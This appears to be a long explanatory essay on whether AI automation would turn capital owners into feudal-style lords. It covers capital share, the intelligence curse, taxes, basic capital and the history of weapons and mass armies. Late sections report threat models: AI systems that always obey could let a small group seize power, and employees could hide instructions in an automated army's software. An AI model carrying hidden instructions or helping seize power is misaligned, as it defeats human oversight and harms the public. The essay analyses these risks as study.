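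Concentrated ownership of capital has little effect on income inequality if capital earns only a small part of all income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms grow most of America's carrots, which hardly affects inequality because carrots are a small part of the economy. The effect of concentrated ownership therefore depends on the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of to workers. In rich countries it has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Piketty expected it to rise as capital accumulated.

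Most economists disagreed, and Trammell and Patel side with them. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds less to output than the first two did. When owners add capital faster than the workforce grows, the return on each machine falls, and wages rise because each worker has more equipment.

How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms use 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2, and if they use 5 per cent more, it is 0.5.

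Suppose that capital earns 30 per cent of income and labour 70 per cent, a ratio of 0.43 to 1, and that capital per worker then rises tenfold. In the standard formula, the ratio changes by a factor of 10 to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 the power is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.043 and capital gets 0.043 ÷ 1.043 of all income, or about 4 per cent. At an elasticity of 2 the power is ½, so the ratio rises to 1.36 and capital gets 1.36 ÷ 2.36, or about 58 per cent. The same formula gives the other effects of the tenfold rise, if technology stays the same:

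| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Wages | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 1.4 times as high | 1.9 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 30% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 58% | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 5.2 times |

In the first row, the owners have ten times as much capital but only a fifth of their old income. In the last row, their income grows fivefold and wages rise by more than half, so a higher capital share does not necessarily make workers poorer.

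Evidence about the past mostly puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that growth should have sped up if capital could do without workers, but rich economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time. The economist Matthew Rognlie, one of Piketty's critics, concluded that piling up capital is partly self-correcting. In an article for Project Syndicate, the economist Bradford DeLong links this to Keynes's hope for "the euthanasia of the rentier", though he answers only "perhaps".

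Full automation would end the self-correction, because robots would not need workers to operate them. The millionth robot could be nearly as useful as the first, so owners could keep adding robots without driving down what each one earns. Machines have raised wages by making capital plentiful compared with workers, much as the Black Death raised them by making workers scarce compared with land. But robots that can do any job would in effect be extra workers, and their owners would collect the pay for their work.

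### Who owns the machines now

The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0.42 for incomes before redistribution in the United States and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth.

They expect worse, because people hold different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, usually their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City is no use for making robots or computer chips. Its price doesn't reflect scarce land either, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture.

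Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and few people own many of them:

| American households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned listed shares, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If all income came from dividends on these shares, the average household in the top 1 per cent would receive 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. This is an extreme case, because it leaves out state pensions and all other income.

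Many of the fastest-growing firms are not publicly listed. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and usually only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel gave xAI as an example of a company that a Gulf sultan could invest in but an ordinary American saver could not. Savers can now buy shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which owns xAI, but they were excluded during years of very fast growth.

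Newcomers might not displace capital owners the way they displaced Britain's landed families. Founders of new companies still displace old money today, but if AI systems start the companies, whoever owns those systems will own the companies too. An heir who squandered a fortune could then never earn another, and neither could his children. Poor countries could no longer catch up in the usual way, by importing machines for their underused workers to operate.

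### Oil states instead of manors

In late 2024 Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, made a similar argument in an essay called *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*. A revised version became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). The argument starts from the difficulty rich people have in turning money into results. Talented people are rare and hard to identify, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay, so a few founders with an idea can beat a rich company. An AI system as good as the best researcher could be copied for anyone who could pay for the computers.

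Drago and Laine conclude that most ways of rising from nothing would disappear. An investment fund could turn its money directly into hundreds of companies run by AI, without looking for founders. Science would no longer offer a way to rise either, and AI would produce so many ideas that human thinkers would have little influence. Drago and Laine expect politics to change least, because most people will want a human to do it. Without some great upheaval, today's owners would become a "permanent aristocracy".

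Drago and Laine compare such an economy directly with feudal society. In their example, a medieval family might be powerful because an ancestor fought at Bosworth, and a future family because an uncle worked at OpenAI. But the medieval nobility was much less permanent than this suggests. The English historian K. B. McFarlane calculated that between 1300 and 1500 about a quarter of noble families died out in the male line every 25 years, which would leave roughly a third of them after a century. Drago and Laine also say that the feudal underclass mostly accepted its position, but in 1381 the townspeople of St Albans rebelled and broke up the abbot's parlour floor to get their millstones back.

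They therefore base their main argument on a comparison with oil states rather than lords. A lord took what he could from his peasants, but he needed them alive and working. Laine wrote in an earlier essay that people were a resource to exploit under feudalism but would be irrelevant after full automation.

A government that relies on taxes from workers has a financial reason to want them educated, healthy and productive, while one that relies on oil doesn't need most of its people for revenue. Drago and Laine think that companies and governments earning their money from AI would likewise have no economic reason to spend on ordinary people. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the finding that many countries rich in minerals are badly governed and have poor populations. In 2022 taxes on company profits supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the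 average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see a rise towards the share that oil supplies in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent) as a sign that the curse had begun.

However, oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one man had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

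The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to what rulers thought they had to do to survive. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a communist-backed rebellion, so he had a strong reason to win people over. Their explanation makes the forecast for AI look worse, since an owner with an automated army might have less to fear from a rebellion.

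Norway avoided the curse because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Its public fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote. The leading AI companies are based in countries including the United States, a long-established democracy, and China, a one-party state, so Norway's experience is encouraging for only some of them. The curse is also disputed. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian.

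### Would people really have no work?

A good objection to all of these forecasts is that they jump to an extreme. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. He argues that this would happen only if people had no advantage in any task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour for ever.

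Capital can keep growing forever only if each new machine earns enough to satisfy savers, however many machines already exist. Savers want perhaps 3 per cent a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the machine's loss of value. Rapid progress increases that loss because new chips make older ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, a new machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price a year. Once additional machines would earn less than that, owners only replace what wears out, and capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

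Albrecht is probably right that a capital share of 100 per cent is a limiting case. But a share of 70 per cent would still reverse the present division of income, and most people own very little capital. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objects in *Dos Capital* that it makes little sense to ask how easily machines replace workers once they have replaced them all. Albrecht's analysis suits the decades in which people still earn wages, while Mowshowitz is discussing what might come afterwards.

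The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that people would run out of work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that the share of Americans working in farming fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent two hundred years later, as people found jobs nobody had imagined. He expects people to keep wanting art, entertainment and company from other people, however good the robots are.

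The farming example is not conclusive, because former farm workers moved into jobs that machines could not yet do. The preference for human company is a better argument. Trammell and Patel allow for this preference by defining full automation loosely. People may still work, and even earn a lot, as long as customers have an acceptable machine-made alternative to whatever those people provide. They expect customers to spend most of their money on the machine-made version as it becomes plentiful.

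Even a small preference for services provided by people could support high wages. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people spent 10 per cent of their income on one another's services, wages would fall from 70 per cent of all income to 10 per cent but would still be about 14 times as high as today. Wages would not stay this high if capital owners spent hardly anything. Trammell and Patel expect the families who end up richest to spend very little, because the wealth of families who reinvest nearly everything grows faster than that of the rest.

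### Would the owners keep their property?

Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AI could do everything while people still controlled it under the property law of 2025. Mowshowitz says this scenario assumes that people stay in charge of the machines, that AI systems own nothing themselves, and that courts protect private property on any scale indefinitely. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it, and that if they could not, they would have trouble trading and making contracts.

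Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared human property titles in such a world to a crayon note reading "I OWN YOU" that someone waves at the sea. *on owning galaxies*, an online essay, calls the belief that AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies a failure of imagination. The Norman Conquest gives these doubts some support, since English landholders had valid titles in 1066 and still lost nearly all their land afterward.

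Trammell and Patel can fairly reply that they set out only to explore what follows if capital drives growth and people go on owning it. In that case, their argument applies to a narrower set of futures than its tone suggests. Doubts about whether property law will keep protecting present owners don't help people who own nothing, since whoever took the property would have no obvious reason to share it.

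Thompson also asks why people should care who owns the robots if robots can make everything for everybody. Mowshowitz agrees that he would happily live a thousand times better while somebody else owned a galaxy. But he denies that markets alone would get him there, because a person with no wage and no capital cannot buy food, however cheap it is.

Somebody would have to give people money, though it need not be a large share of output. If output per person grew tenfold, a tax of 10 per cent of output could pay every American as much as the country now produces per person, roughly $90,000 a year.

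Scott Alexander thinks rule by a few rich owners is unlikely. In his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls it a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for all. Even in that case, he writes, people would be fine, because some of the owners would be generous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has promised to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. Ghent also expected his barons to be benevolent, but out of fear of the voters. Owners who no longer needed workers or feared voters would be giving purely out of kindness, and their heirs might not be as generous.

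### Why machines are harder to tax than land

The comparison with lords misleads most about how a government could take a share of the owners' income. Suppose a field earns its owner £100 a year in rent, and the government taxes him £60. He still does better by renting out the field than by leaving it empty, and he cannot move it abroad. The field would sell for less but grow as much wheat as before. Followers of the American economist Henry George have argued for a tax on land rent since the nineteenth century.

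Machines differ from land because people have to keep building them. If savers require a 4 per cent annual return after tax, a 20 per cent tax on capital income means that a new machine has to earn 5 per cent before tax, so owners build fewer machines. Albrecht points out that workers then have less equipment and earn less, so much of the tax on capital falls on wages. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more strongly owners respond to the tax, so he concludes that Trammell and Patel's forecast undermines their remedy.

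The tax's effect on wages is a serious problem while most people still earn them, but it largely disappears under full automation, because there are hardly any wages left to fall. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would still slow growth, and by more than it does now, since growth would come mainly from adding machines. They would accept slower growth to limit inequality. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue returned in equal payments, would not slow growth in such an economy. But ownership of the machines would still become more concentrated, though more slowly, until a few people held nearly all of them.

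Owners can also move their machines, mostly by building the next ones elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If machines earn 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all the earnings into the lower-tax country, that country will have twice as much of his capital as the other in around a decade. If they earn 100 per cent, it takes no more than a year. AI hardware wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, which speeds up the move, and robot factories would not need a local workforce. SpaceX can already choose where to put its data centres, and Brownsville's commissioners knew this when they let one leave the city.

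Taxing only land and other natural resources would avoid these problems, but it would not raise enough to limit inequality. These resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and a government cannot collect more than they earn. If the tax on the field rose to £110, nobody would want to own it. City land earns more, but mostly because people want to live and work near each other, and that would matter less if machines did the work.

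Eventually land might become scarce again. Trammell and Patel expect resources to take most of the world's income if people ever cover the planet with solar panels and robot factories. That economy would be more like a feudal one, with the income going to whoever controlled the land. They think this may be a long way off.

A country whose people do not own the AI companies also has difficulty taxing the owners' income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that pays foreign owners for the use of AI. In the model, taxes on company profits, robots and computing largely miss the owners' extra income, because it leaves the country as a licence fee. Only a charge on the companies' local sales, or on the fee as it crosses the border, reaches it. In the basic case, foreigners come to own about 70 per cent of the country's capital, though the exact figures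 depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The problem resembles that of Irish tenants whose landlords lived in England.

American politicians and business people have proposed simpler taxes. In 2026 the investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge on every token that AI companies process, and Amodei mentioned a 3 per cent levy on revenue. Critics of Cuban's idea replied that AI companies decide what counts as a token and could reduce the count. Prices per token have also fallen so fast that any fixed charge would soon be either far too high or negligible.

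A single worldwide tax on capital would prevent owners from playing countries off against each other. Trammell and Patel support one but doubt that governments would agree to it, since a country that stayed out could attract so much capital that it outgrew the others. Recent proposals have met with little enthusiasm. In June 2026 a team led by Piketty called for rich countries to invest 10 per cent of their output in poor ones, about 25 times what they now give in aid. Rapley (2026) wrote that only comfortable academics could have thought of the plan.

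### Sharing the income or sharing the machines

Drago and Laine would rather prevent the problem. They want companies to build AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them, and to give everyone some control over AI of their own. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour essential forever is hopeless, because replacing it becomes more profitable as wages rise.

If that is right, governments will have to decide what to give people instead of wages. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives ordinary people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.

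| Proposal | What people receive | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | The state loses the will or the power to tax the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | Officials keep the money or misuse the votes |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | People sell them, or courts stop protecting small shareholders |
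| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can shut down particular machines | Someone uses the device recklessly or takes it away |

A sovereign wealth fund keeps collecting dividends from a company that moves abroad, while a national tax may no longer raise money from it. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and Norway uses its fund to help pay for public services. In 2025 Congress took a small first step towards basic capital when it decided to put $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7 per cent a year, that grows to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Piketty has proposed giving every 25-year-old €120,000.

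The objection to a basic income is that its recipients have nothing to bargain with. Governments began to share power with workers when they needed them in factories and could not ignore their strikes, so they might stop once they no longer need them. Trammell and Ho think this is too pessimistic. Every rich country has for decades supported large numbers of people who do little or no paid work, above all pensioners. However, pensioners have votes and working relatives, and the workers who pay for them expect to need pensions themselves, whereas owners of robots would not expect to need the basic income they fund.

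Equal payments would also not keep people equal. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a $50,000 basic income in a year when investments grow a thousandfold. Someone who saved half of it would have $25 million at the end of the year, and a neighbour who spent it all would have nothing. Most people would have good reason to buy capital with their payments, but some would not, which is one argument for giving people shares they cannot sell. Trammell and Ho also argue that wide ownership protects everyone from a few owners who might use their machines to take over the government, so each person's shares benefit others too.

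Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches sound cartoonish, but include them to show what full direct control over capital would mean. A strike works because the owner needs the strikers, and a kill switch would give that power back to people whose work nobody needed. But a badly designed switch could let one angry person cut off a hospital's power. A poor family might also sell its switch to the machine's owner unless the law forbade it, just as American law already stops people from borrowing against their future Social Security pensions.

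## Knights, mass armies and automated weapons

An owner who no longer needed workers might still need soldiers and police to guard the machines, and soldiers can refuse orders much as workers can strike. Medieval lords had the same problem, since their vassals and paid men could change sides. The historian James (2023) traces the aristocracy's early claim to political power to its ability to fight. In a broader theory, the price of weapons decides who shares in power. When good weapons are expensive, the few who can afford them rule everyone else, but when they are cheap, rulers need many fighters and have to offer them something in return.

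### What a warrior cost

The usual example is bronze and iron. Bronze contains tin, which is rare, so a Bronze Age ruler could equip only a small elite, who fought from chariots. Iron ore is common, so once smiths learned to work it, rulers could arm much of the population, and massed infantry replaced the chariots. Drago and Laine retell this story in The Intelligence Curse, adding that power became less centralised and economic inequality fell.

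Knights were expensive too. In the 1340s the English king paid a knight two shillings a day and an archer on foot threepence, so one knight cost as much as eight archers. The Crown usually expected men with £40 a year from land to become knights, and £40 was about Merton College's whole profit from Cuxham before the plague. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reviews a model that predicts monarchies where military technology favours looters, such as horsemen, over producers.

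Ancient Greece suggests that cost is only part of the explanation. Athens needed about 170 rowers for each warship, mostly poorer citizens, and a fifth-century Athenian who disliked democracy admitted it was fair for them to have power because they rowed the ships. Spartan infantry carried much the same spear and shield as other Greeks, but a small body of citizens ruled a far larger population of unfree farmers. Carugati (2022) also points to an influence in the other direction. City-states whose politics centred on their citizens could mobilise much of the population with little resistance, so a Greek city might have a large army because its citizens already had a say.

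### The stirrup

Historians argued for a long time about what the stirrup caused. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White used it to explain the origin of the fief. The German historian Heinrich Brunner had argued in the nineteenth century that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel built up his cavalry to fight Muslim invaders from Spain, and took church land to pay for it. White accepted most of this theory but rejected Brunner's claim that the invasion was the cause, which he called the theory's "keystone" in a passage that Sloan quotes.

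White instead based his explanation on the stirrup. He thought a horseman without stirrups could not put much force behind a lance, because the impact might knock him off. Stirrups braced him, so he could hold the lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the moving horse. According to White, Martel saw the possibilities in the 730s, wanted many more such horsemen, and granted warriors land so that they could keep warhorses and serve him.

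Peter Sawyer attacked White's book within a year. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach discredited White's evidence so thoroughly that the debate went quiet, according to Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy*. The dates were wrong, since the Franks seem to have adopted stirrups widely only after Martel's time. Arab sources also describe the Franks fighting on foot when Martel won near Tours in 732. *Warfare and Society in the Carolingian Ostmark* adds that charging horsemen were little use in sieges or marshes. At Hastings in 1066 the Anglo-Saxons fought on foot although they knew about stirrups, and the Bayeux Tapestry shows Norman riders throwing their lances or stabbing overhand.

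Experiments then disproved the claim about balance. Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns, and the historian and horsewoman Ann Hyland found that it held her securely without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the force of lance blows. Stirrups added less than 30 per cent, whereas fifteenth-century war saddles and lance rests doubled a blow's energy.

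The military historian Stephen Morillo nearly reverses White's explanation. He argues that knights dominated warfare because governments were already too weak to recruit and train good infantry, while rural upper classes could bring up their sons to ride and fight. White had written that a new technology "merely opens a door", though elsewhere he called some of its results inevitable.

### Guns, railways and the vote

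In *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, the American economics writer Noah Smith (2014) gives the gun as large a role as White gave the stirrup. He argues that noblemen who had trained all their lives dominated battles around 1400, until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' practice could shoot one off his horse. He says rulers then had to motivate large numbers of ordinary men. Smith calls the centuries since then the age of "People Power", and thinks the gun may have freed people from aristocrats.

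The dates fit this theory badly too. Flemish townsmen with pikes and clubs destroyed an army of French knights at Courtrai in 1302, and serfdom in England declined after the plague, before handguns mattered much. Armies with muskets then served absolute kings for generations. Louis XIV had more than 300,000 soldiers in the 1690s and never convened the Estates General.

Railways may have contributed more than guns to the growth of armies. In a 2014 study of the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage concluded that armies grew so large in the nineteenth century because trains could carry and supply them. Late in the twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. The sociologist Morris Janowitz had predicted "the decline of the mass army" in 1972, and Ferguson (2025) notes that later trends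 supported him.

Scheve and Stasavage have also produced some of the best evidence that mass armies led to redistribution. In a 2012 study they collected top inheritance tax rates for nineteen countries from 1816 to 2000 and tested two explanations for why the rates rose: that more people had gained the vote, and that the country had fought a war with at least 2 per cent of its population in the armed forces. They compared the change in tax rates in countries that had each experience with the change over the same years in countries that had not. Mass war raised top rates substantially, while wider suffrage had little effect.

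Scheve and Stasavage attribute the higher taxes on the rich during mass-army wars to an argument about fairness. If the state conscripted poor men to fight, people said, it should conscript the money of the rich, who were often too old to serve or were profiting from the war. Britain's top rate of income tax rose from about 8 per cent before the First World War to over 50 per cent by the end. Governments in large wars also need more money, so the study cannot show that soldiers' bargaining power caused all of the increase. Scheve and Stasavage reply that governments needed money for wars with small armies too, but taxed the rich much less to pay for them.

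Military service also helped people win the vote. In 1918 Parliament enfranchised nearly all British men from the age of 21 and men in the forces from 19, and it took the vote away for five years from many conscientious objectors. Swedish campaigners used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", and Swedish men gained a general right to vote in 1909, eight years after the country adopted general conscription. But Prussia conscripted men from 1814 and, until 1918, weighted their votes by the taxes they paid. Conscription therefore gave men a good argument for the vote, but a strong government could ignore it for a century.

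### Which kinds of state survive

Morgan MacInnes and colleagues turned the story of bronze and iron into a general model in *Anarchy as Architect*, published in International Studies Quarterly (2024). "Anarchy" here means that no world government protects states from one another. Each state therefore has to choose an internal structure strong enough to survive. A new technology makes new kinds of state possible. Competition spreads good treatment if the strongest of them treat people well, as it did when industrial countries needed educated workers, but other states may have to copy the strongest even if they treat people badly.

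A technology that makes better societies possible can still leave people worse off, as the invented numbers below show. Suppose rivals conquer any state that is less than 90 per cent as strong as the strongest.

| Kind of state | Strength | Welfare of its people |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy with a conscript army | 10 | 7 |
| Dictatorship with a conscript army | 8 | 3 |
| Democracy with an automated army | 16 | 9 |
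| Dictatorship with an automated army | 20 | 2 |

Before automation, a state needs a strength of 9 to survive, so only the democracy lasts, and welfare is 7. Automation raises the minimum to 18. The automated democracy would be the best of the four states to live in, but it is too weak to survive, and welfare falls to 2. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes MacInnes and colleagues' conclusion that under competitive conditions, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is ...".

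The result depends on how quickly weaker states lose their independence. If states could survive with 75 per cent of the strongest one's strength, the automated democracy would last. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, and allies, nuclear weapons and distance protect many other countries. A dictatorship would also not obviously use automated weapons better, though it might have fewer scruples about them.

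### Soldiers who cannot refuse

MacInnes and colleagues are concerned with pressure from foreign rivals, while Smith worries about what rulers could do to their own people. In the version of his essay that Quartz republished as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*, he argues that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over to stay in power, but that rulers would no longer have to once robot armies became cheaper than infantry. Smith also doubts that a basic income would protect people who had lost their jobs to machines, because it requires taxing the rich, and "the Robot Lords will have the guns". He imagines these lords in guarded estates while everyone else goes hungry outside.

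*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even a dictator relies on officials, police and soldiers, who can abandon him if they are dissatisfied. If AI systems that always obeyed him did their jobs, he would lose this reason for restraint. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that such systems could let a small group in a government or an AI company seize power with very few accomplices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that employees of a company that built an automated army might hide instructions in the army's software, and that a leading company might even build its own army. Of these possibilities, a company with its own army comes closest to making capital owners into lords.

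Soldiers have sometimes stopped rulers by refusing to obey them. In July 1789 many of the French Guards, a royal regiment in Paris, joined the crowd that took the Bastille. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But federal troops helped break the Pullman boycott in 1894, and Colorado militiamen fired on the miners' camp at Ludlow. Soldiers' disobedience is an unreliable protection, although a ruler who cannot predict what his troops will do has some reason to be careful.

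The war in Ukraine partly supports Smith. His 2025 Noahpinion post *The future of war is the future of society* cites reports that drones caused most daily casualties and that very few infantry remained near the front. The US Army was ordering a million drones. It also has trouble finding recruits, since 77 per cent of young Americans were unfit to serve, according to James. But human pilots flew nearly all of Ukraine's drones, and they were scarce and had become a main target. Ukraine was also short of soldiers and lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, so the first big drone war still needed a mass army.

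Many of these drones cost only a few hundred dollars. Whether a weapon needs a willing person to use it matters more than its low price, which ought to spread power by the reasoning about bronze and iron. A billion dollars would pay 10,000 soldiers $100,000 each for a year, and any of them could refuse an order. The same money would buy two million drones at $500 each. The buyer still depends on other people's consent if every drone needs a pilot, but if the drones find and attack targets by themselves, he depends only on the engineers and suppliers who keep them working.

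### Power to do damage

Trammell and Patel predict that capital owners will end up with almost everything, but they do not think this would necessarily leave other people powerless, because power can also come from being able to do damage. People whose work nobody needs could still sabotage data centres, attack power lines or build their own drones, and owners might pay to avoid that.

There is good evidence that damage can win concessions. In 1830 and 1831 English farm labourers rioted over low pay and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck compared the number of riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies with the results of the 1831 election, which decided whether Parliament would reform itself. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. Aidt and Franck concluded in 2015 that voters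 who had seen the violence at first hand became more willing to share power.

The rioters gained little from this. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported about 500 to Australia, and the reform of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884. Damage can frighten the people in power into a concession, but the people who did the damage may not benefit from it.

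Automated weapons could make it easier to do damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that building a swarm of drones is much cheaper than defending against one, and calculates that a large aircraft hangar could hold an insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. But a ruler could use the same weapons, and AI surveillance could help find saboteurs before they acted. So Trammell and Patel's point is strongest where attackers can hide. It is also not very reassuring, because a society where people keep their rights by threatening power stations would be dangerous.

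### Who commands the weapons

The main difference from feudal lords is that today's capital owners sell weapons and services to states, which control their use. The American company Anduril built a pilotless fighter that first flew in October 2025, but the US Air Force decides whether to buy it and where to send it. Anduril also needs the government's permission to sell such weapons abroad. A French lord of the 1780s could still own a law court, but Anduril's owners have no comparable right to use the weapons they make.

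Some medieval lords were military contractors too. In 1415 the Duke of Clarence, Henry V's brother, agreed to bring 240 men-at-arms and 720 archers to the invasion of France, and the king paid their wages. But these men followed the duke, and great lords could turn such followings against the Crown, as the Earl of Warwick did when he drove Edward IV out of England in 1470.

A modern supplier can refuse to help, which matters most when it has no rival. In September 2022 Elon Musk declined to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet to the coast of Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted it for an attack with sea drones. Nobody else had a comparable network. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, the Pentagon labelled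 the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and won an early ruling in California but lost one in Washington.

States have occasionally let private owners command armies. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin ran the Wagner Group, a private army that fought in Ukraine largely on Russian government money. In June 2023 he sent thousands of its men towards Moscow, called them back the same day, and died in a plane crash two months later. The East India Company, whose shares traded in London, had more than 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century and collected taxes and ran courts across much of India. The company was much closer to feudalism in the political sense than any technology company is now. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year Parliament gave its army and territory to the Crown.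 Its shareholders kept receiving a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year until 1874.

Parliament could take over the company's army because soldiers and officials would accept the Crown as their new commander. Automated weapons might make such a transfer harder. A government that buys them has to know whose instructions the software will follow, and if only the supplier can check, the legal right to command the weapons may not give the government control of them.
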